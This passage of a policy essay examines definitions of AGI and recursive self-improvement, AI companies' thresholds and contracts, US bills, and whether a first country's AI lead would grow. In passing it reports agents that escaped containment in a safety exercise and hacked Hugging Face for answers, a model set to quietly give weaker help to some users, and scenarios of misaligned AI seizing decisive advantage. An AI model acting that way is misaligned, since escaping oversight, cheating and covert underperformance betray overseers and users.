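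Full autonomy doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without humans. An AI that was adequate at AI research could build its successor alone and still take longer than the people it replaced. The work would go faster without humans only at a later point, which Cotra calls "supremacy".

Even a single writer may use "recursive self-improvement" in several senses. According to Cunningham's list, Clark separated a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs keeps compounding. Clark and Favaro wrote in June 2026 that the fully autonomous kind had not arrived and was not inevitable. Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they mean different things by the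 term.

The meaning of "self" in "self-improvement" has changed too. In 2007 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase for a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself. At today's labs, a model usually helps build a different model. This difference has little effect on the speed of progress, but it means people can still stop between one model and the next.

METR's researchers decided not to use the term in a technical sense in their economic models. Instead, they ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

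### Where AI companies set their thresholds

AI companies need a more practical test, because their safety policies call for stronger safeguards as AI takes over AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's models reach the threshold if either of these is true:

- They could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
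- AI progress is running, or will soon run, at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

Anthropic measures progress rather than effort. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

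OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds from Anthropic's in the 2025 versions of their policies. OpenAI's lower threshold was a model that helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its higher threshold was either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind had one threshold for substantially faster AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. A model that doubled the speed of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but still be far below OpenAI's higher one.

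None of these thresholds requires AGI, only enough skill at AI research.

Anthropic's reports show how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. In September, the company wrote that Mythos 5.1 was still well below its researchers and engineers in ability. It reached the same overall verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

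His objection relied on an outside study by METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

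These figures are close enough to Anthropic's threshold that the choice of baseline matters. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would have multiplied that by about 1.7, just short of a doubling, even though progress doubled relative to the old rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

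METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report for overlooking a gradual route. METR (2026) argued in May that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. A government that waited for AI to replace every researcher could miss most of the acceleration.

Other governments may not be able to tell either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. If companies keep such evidence secret, a country's rivals might not know that it was the first to have AI that greatly accelerates AI research.

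### Does matching humans lead to self-improvement?

In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) argues that because AGI is as smart as any human, it will know how to improve itself at least as well as people know how to improve it. He writes that superintelligence will quickly follow.

It is a reasonable guess about very capable systems. It almost follows from Aguirre's definition, which requires expert performance in essentially everything, but not from the common definition, because "most cognitive tasks" may exclude research, or a small part of it.

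That last gap could matter a lot. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky considers AI that can do 99% of what scientific and technological progress requires. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. Suppose people still have to do 1% of the work at their old speed, and it can't overlap with the rest. Even if AI does everything else instantly, progress can be at most 100 times as fast. If people have to do 10%, the limit is ten times. Karnofsky accepts that his predictions require extreme automation, but replies that only a few activities need to be automated to that degree, such as making computers, solar panels and robots.

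Defining AGI as matching a human researcher also doesn't specify how many AI researchers there are or how fast they work. People have done AI research for decades, and one more researcher of the same ability would hardly change its pace. Forecasters who expect an explosion often include large numbers in their definitions. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, for example, imagine replacing each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much thinking. A country with AGI might manage this, but only if it had enough chips.

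Somebody must also assign the AI to AI research. The owner might prefer to sell its services or, for safety reasons, forbid it to work on its successors. Cotra is probably right that most AI companies would automate their research quickly, since they are already trying to, but a government could change what they do.

Finally, one improvement may not lead to another. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) describes the doubts of Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who wrote his dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang said in June that people still decided which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI was not good enough at judging its own results. An AI that can't tell an improvement from a mistake might stop improving after one round. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build self-improving AI, thinks the remaining obstacles have known solutions that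 need refining, but he put the chance of such a system at about 10% within two years and 50% within five.

Good judgment alone would not keep the improvements large. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers stated the other assumption needed, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That may be false if the easy improvements come first. If each generation of AI gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain, even if the improvements continued forever.

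## The view that no single threshold matters, and definitions used in contracts and law

Most people who define AGI assume that reaching it would matter, whether they compare AI with people or require it to improve itself. A minority doubt this because they think the term covers several kinds of system with different consequences, so reaching any one threshold would determine little about a country's economy, army or next generation of AI. Companies and legislators have had to set thresholds anyway, because contracts and criminal laws need them, and their attempts show how well the term works in practice.

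### Why AGI might not be a milestone

In their 2025 AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear endpoint, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the weapon changed world politics almost at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI. People would disagree about whether it had arrived, and a company's announcement would give businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

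They imagine a much better version of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run programs while it reasoned. This version could find any page it needed and run any code. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and win. It would match or beat people at so many tasks that it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI. But they expect it would fail badly at many real-world tasks, and it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it.

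Kapoor and Narayanan think every type of definition has a serious flaw. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effect on the world, which depends on law and custom as well as on the AI. If no country lets an AI run large medical experiments on people, no AI can do all of a medical researcher's job, however capable it is. Other definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it understands causes, and these are hard to observe. Tests of behaviour are easier to carry out, but they encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests and may be of little use elsewhere. The complaint about the charter is fair. Morris and colleagues made a similar one, and their own levels avoid the problem by measuring ability rather than use.

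They also distinguish capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to change the world. Power depends on what people connect a system to. Two countries with the same AGI would get very different results from it if one let it order materials and direct experiments while the other used it only to answer questions.

Most of the economic benefit would also take time, because firms have to build products, train staff and reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that electricity raised productivity in American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. But they add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that a capable enough AI might speed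 up its own adoption.

Slow adoption is a weaker argument for AI research, because an AI company can immediately use a new model to help build the next one, without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would accelerate progress without limit, because computing is costly, some data can only be gathered slowly from the real world, and researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. But they admit they could be wrong, and they want early-warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They think recursive self-improvement might be a threshold that matters, though AGI is not, and they point out that either could arrive long before the other.

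### A family of concepts

Writing for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of AGI. They call AGI "a family of related concepts" and list eight definitions. The least demanding require AI to do most jobs about as well as a typical person. Others require it to beat top experts at virtually everything, pursue goals of its own, automate AI research, or change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

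They also separate three events that people often treat as one: an AI with a given ability first exists, people put it into wide use, and it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The choice of wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to the time it takes to put AI to use, but also cite the gap as an example of how much the phrasing of a question affects the answer. The dates themselves are now of little use because the survey came before three years of rapid progress. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants'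 recommendations also varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they would have.

Clearing up the definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They consider AGI a poor milestone but think some other milestones matter. They suggest that governments should rethink their plans if AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

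### Claims that AGI has already arrived

If AGI could arrive without any obvious change, it may be here already. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called GPT-4 and two of its successors a form of AGI in a 2024 court filing against OpenAI. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen said much the same of o3. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models may qualify, because Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers. Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman made their announcements after the release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026. These people were referring to at least four generations of AI, so they would disagree about the year AGI arrived even if they were all right by their own standards.

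*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests a typical version of the claim: that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper applies several kinds of definition to the evidence from 2024 and 2025 and reaches different verdicts:

- If AGI means doing better than people on a chosen set of tasks, the claim can succeed, provided that everyone accepts the set as broad enough.
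- If it means replacing people in most valuable work, there was too little evidence about jobs to decide.
- On Morris and colleagues' levels, the systems were only Emerging.
- On the Hendrycks score they fell short, mainly because they lacked long-term memory.
- If it means learning new skills efficiently, they also fell short. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which people find easy.

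The paper attributes the claim's appeal to an unstated change of standard. "A well-educated adult" suggests someone with a full set of mental abilities, but the claim rests only on the tasks where the AI does better. This is a good explanation, although a single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring. Some of the evidence is also out of date, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 show.

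People who think AGI is here can reply that their critics are the ones changing the standard. If a system does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, it may seem arbitrary to demand that it also remember like a human or solve abstract puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts this as a legitimate reason to choose a definition based on performance or economic value. It asks only that people make the argument openly and disclose what they stand to gain from the conclusion.

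Accepting the claim in Musk's filing that GPT-4 was AGI would make it harder to argue that the first country to reach AGI stays ahead. By that standard, the United States had AGI by 2024, yet Raschka's count put the best downloadable Chinese model only about three months behind in December 2026. Anyone who sets the threshold that low has to explain why crossing it first didn't produce a larger lead. Those who expect a lasting lead need a threshold that nobody had crossed by then, and the ability to automate AI research is the obvious candidate.

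### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For nearly seven years, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI depended partly on when AGI would arrive, because Microsoft would then lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter, but Willison observes that a contract needs something more concrete.

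In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would have AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information described the documents containing this definition in December 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit test as an addition to the comparison with human workers. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

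A profit test depends on market conditions as well as on what the system can do. A system that did one lucrative job well might pass it, while one that did brilliant research but was used only inside OpenAI might have no sales at all. The test was also open to dispute, because the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profits. Fletcher and Khan question what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit, and warn that such a threshold can reward delay and ambiguity.

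The two companies also had opposite interests in the answer. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. That month, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any such declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI, but a good deal still depended on the panel:

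- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, as The Decoder reported.

Majumdar proves that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is an AGI. This casts doubt on whether anyone could certify AGI, but a panel would have to judge only one system, which it could test on a sample of tasks, accepting some risk of error. His more relevant point is that a system is general only relative to a stated set of tasks. The companies had not disclosed their 2023 agreement, and in February 2026 they said only that the contractual definition was unchanged, so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had specified any tasks.

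The panel's role didn't last long. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced terms with Microsoft based on dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. About five months later, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but his remark did not affect the published terms.

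This is fairly good evidence that the term "AGI" works badly when money depends on it, since both companies had strong reasons to define it well. But the new contract terms also changed other things, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, so the difficulty of defining AGI may not have been the main reason for them.

### AGI and superintelligence in American law

American policy texts disagree on whether AGI or superintelligence is more advanced. When the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, it described AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. That is close to what most researchers call superintelligence. The Commission's definition doesn't require self-direction or self-improvement, though a system that met it could do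 AI research.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has the opposite problem. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that people could easily modify to do so. This is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and perhaps less demanding, since a "broad range" need not be most tasks. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If Congress used both texts, it could fund a race to AGI while banning a less capable system as superintelligence.

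An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, comes closer to combining all the criteria. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill as requiring the government to assess systems that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. The word "potentially" makes it unclear whether a system must be able to modify itself to count.

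The ban also covers less advanced systems. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the ban lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. A system could have this trait without general intelligence or self-direction, so a specialised program that designed much better training methods might qualify.

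Another trait is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement mentioned more than a thousand OpenAI agents that escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The incident was alarming whether or not the agents were AGI, so lawmakers have good reason to name specific abilities.

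Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use, because its sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is a serious problem because the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Whether the argument would succeed in court depends on how much of the research an AI must be able to automate. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The ban already applies if automating part of the research is enough, but not if the law means all of it, since people were still doing or closely supervising about three-quarters of the work.

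Casar has since called for a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would therefore need a definition. A ban using Musk's definition, which counts any feedback, could stop engineers from using AI to write code for the next model. Favaro and Clark define the term as AI developing its successor without people, and a ban on that would have covered nothing that existed in June 2026.

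### Six definitions compared

The table compares six definitions with the evidence available in late 2026. The last one, from the RAND review, requires AI to automate all or nearly all of AI research. Even people who expect rapid progress don't think AI has met this definition. In November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months.

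| Definition | What it measures | Requires self-improvement? | Do present systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No | Disputed. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but there is no agreed list of tasks. |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | No | Probably not. Hong found that the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. |
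| Hendrycks score | Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | No | Not on the latest published score, which was 57% for GPT-5 in 2025. Newer models are much stronger. |
| Chollet's skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns new skills | No | Unclear. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software, but the definition has no pass mark for AGI. |
| "Superintelligence" in Sanders and Casar's summary | Matching people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | No | Arguably yes. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, reading and writing on the Hendrycks score, and "broad" has no stated minimum. |
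| Automated AI research (Sarma and colleagues) | Doing all or nearly all of AI research and development | Yes | No. AI did 26% of this work at Anthropic with only high-level supervision in August 2026, according to GovAI. |

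## The case that the first country would extend its lead

People who expect the first country to stay ahead often treat three claims as one: that its lead would last, that the lead would grow, and that it would let the country dominate everyone else. But a lead could last for decades without growing, and a country with a short lead could become dominant if it used that lead before its rivals caught up.

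### A takeoff that only one project completes

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for dominance in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the "takeoff". In his account, a system improves at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. The system itself eventually starts to supply most of that effort, at a point he called the crossover. Each improvement then adds to the effort, so progress speeds up unless the difficulty rises just as quickly.

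Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competitors, which in past technology races was often months or years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union. If a takeoff lasted only days, the front-runner would probably finish before the next project had started its own. It would have the world's only superintelligence, and perhaps the means to stop anyone else from building one. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects could go through it together, so Bostrom thought a single winner was much less likely.

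His argument therefore depends on speed. AI has so far improved over years rather than days, so it matters whether a slower takeoff could have the same result.

### Dominance without a sudden jump

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that the first country could extend its lead. In his essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he grants the gradual view, that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then argues that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he imagines the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 with its tanks and aircraft.

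If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a 30-year gap in technology opens up in between about four months and three years. A lead of that length is fairly ordinary. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He worried mainly that a misaligned AI inside the leading project, rather than a government, would use that ability.

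Kokotajlo assumes only that the follower's time lag stays constant while progress speeds up. That assumption is the weakest part of his argument, because copying may speed up too. A follower that once needed three years to reproduce an invention might need a few months if it also had AI to do the work.

### When months become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to the United States and China in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists, each much smarter than the best human, that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The country that had them would also automate its factories, and its economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

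Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how decisive a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, dug in and about as numerous as the American-led coalition. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage those weapons.

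A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so the arithmetic works for a lead of two or three years, which would be worth 20 or 30 years of ordinary progress. A three-month lead would be worth only two and a half years. Aschenbrenner's further claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" requires a much faster intelligence explosion, in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it in those months. The Gulf War comparison also makes the case look stronger than it is, since the coalition had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war began.

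*Situational Awareness* makes all three claims. Aschenbrenner writes that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind". But he doesn't think the leader would stay ahead automatically. He thinks China could build power plants faster than the United States and steal the key algorithms. It could also steal a finished automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, and if it took fewer precautions, it might reach superintelligence first. He mostly advises the United States to guard its laboratories.

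### How more chips could become a growing lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the case more cautiously, and he rarely defines the goal as AGI. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) expected that by 2027 AI would be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering, "a country of geniuses contained in a data center". Such AI would be well beyond AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Amodei and Pottinger told the incoming Trump administration that it had a chance to secure a "historic advantage".

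Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason at length. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* described two possible worlds. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have powerful AI. China might then pull ahead overall, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and had a large industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. They might turn this temporary lead into "a durable advantage", since AI can help make smarter AI, but Amodei said it was unclear whether such a world would last.

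By May 2026 his company was more confident. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes that the United States could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and describes a future in which "the lead is growing". The reasoning goes like this:

1. The United States and its allies have far more chips. One analysis put Huawei's output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, measured by total processing power, and expected 2% in 2027.
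2. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, and more experiments lead to better algorithms.
3. As AI does more of the research, it turns chips into better AI even faster.
4. Better AI attracts allies, customers and skilled researchers, which strengthens the leader again.

In the good scenario, American laboratories release a major new model in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, China stays only a few months behind and makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster. The outcome depends on whether the US government stops chip smuggling, keeps Chinese firms from using foreign data centres, and prevents distillation, which is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

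So the lead that compounds in this account is mostly a lead in chips. A country that reached AGI first but had fewer chips than its rival would get little from steps 1 and 2. Nvidia outproduces Huawei by about 25 to one, yet Anthropic put the American lead in models at only "at least several months". Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories get around the controls, and it cites several cases. That may be right, but then the lead grows only if the controls work much better than they have so far.

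Anthropic also rejects the idea that one side can win the AI race for good. It expects countries to keep competing over how AI develops, how widely each country uses it and whose systems the rest of the world buys. In its good scenario, the United States has a "commanding" lead that deters aggression but falls well short of world domination.

### How efficiency gains stack

In November 2026, Anthropic told investors why its lead should be hard to copy. In a video for its initial public offering, transcribed by Willison (2026), the company explained "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it get more out of the same chips. In its example, a model takes 100 units of compute to train. A fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units, or use all 100 to train a better model that would previously have needed 400.

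The multipliers "stack" because each one multiplies the effect of the others:

effective compute = physical compute × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ …

If the company followed the fourfold gain with a twofold one, its 100 units would do the work of 800. Amodei wrote in 2025 that laboratories often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2 and occasionally about 10. Even the small gains compound quickly, since ten multipliers of 1.2 together produce a gain of a little over sixfold.

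Stacking multipliers doesn't by itself widen a lead. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 units of compute, and one has a secret fourfold multiplier that gives it 400 effective units. If both then discover a new twofold gain, they have 800 and 200, and the leader still has four times as much effective compute. That ratio grows only if the leader finds multipliers faster than its rival does. Anthropic expects the leader to do so, because it believes Claude will eventually find multipliers "entirely by itself", at an increasing rate. Whether research would keep accelerating is a separate question.

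The leader also has to keep its multipliers secret. In 2025 Amodei expected both American and Chinese laboratories to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency gains soon, and there is no obvious reason why ideas should spread only from China to the United States. The investor video is about Anthropic's advantage over other companies. If OpenAI fell behind because of that advantage, the United States would be no further ahead of China.

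A leader could also widen the gap by denying rivals the use of its best AI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would quietly give less effective help to people building frontier language models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it backed down after researchers objected. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, had already pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use its top model for frontier research, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power.

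### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want a lead because the leader could slow down and still be ahead. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave the example of a country that is two years ahead and spends six months of that lead making its AI safe.

In September 2026, allowing for a slowdown became Amodei's main use for a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called for companies to slow down in three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. But Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him as saying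 the slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China's. If the American companies slowed by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Amodei also claims here that a Chinese lead would bring dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his warning that China would be able to "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but he argues that having the better model isn't enough to dominate anyone, because somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the drones and get them to the battlefield. The objection is fair, and Amodei's own remark about China's industrial base in 2025 supports it.

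The rule treats the lead as time that a country can use to slow down. If the lead would otherwise stay the same, slowing down for a month shortens it by a month. If being ahead makes the lead grow, slowing down for a month early on shortens it by more, because the country also loses that growth. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead was only months long. His plan therefore requires either a longer lead, which explains his interest in chip controls, or an agreement with China.

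At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed legal speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he had once hoped that recursive self-improvement might make a temporary American lead durable, so a country that obeyed the limit would give up part of that advantage.

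The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, takes the danger of losing a race seriously but draws a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. It would go on developing AI only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

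### Who makes which claim

| Source | The lead lasts | The lead grows | The lead becomes dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes, if the leader blocks its rivals | Yes, during a fast takeoff | Likely after a fast takeoff, much less so after a slow one |
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | For long enough to matter | Not in months, but each month is worth more | At least a 30% chance that one project could achieve it |
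| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Perhaps permanently | Yes, in military and economic power | Yes, with a lead of years and possibly months |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Possibly | Possibly, as AI improves AI | A "commanding" lead for either side |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Yes, if chip controls hold | Yes, under the same condition | No final victory |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Only if the United States protects it | Not part of the argument for pacing | Yes, if China leads |
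| Anthropic's investor video, November 2026 | "Hard to replicate" | Yes, as AI finds multipliers faster | Not discussed |

### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind those controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded.

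According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular among American policymakers: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. But these ideas spread mainly after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls began, so they may have done more to sustain the policy than to start it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the shift earlier. It says that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about misuse of AI turned into a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

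The Trump administration kept the goal of winning but changed what it meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. That kind of lead might last whether or not AI ever improves itself, because customers find it hard to switch.

US officials continued to make the older argument in the week after Amodei's September essay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China if there were a moratorium on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that staying ahead was important. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts saw little difference between the two camps because both wanted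 to contain China.

### Who profits from the argument

Some of the people making this argument stand to gain a lot from it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on distillation. Both measures would protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic sold the shares in November at $83 each, and *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the sale the largest of its kind in history.

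Anthropic's statements to investors are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's statements to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as Anthropic's warning that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan and that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

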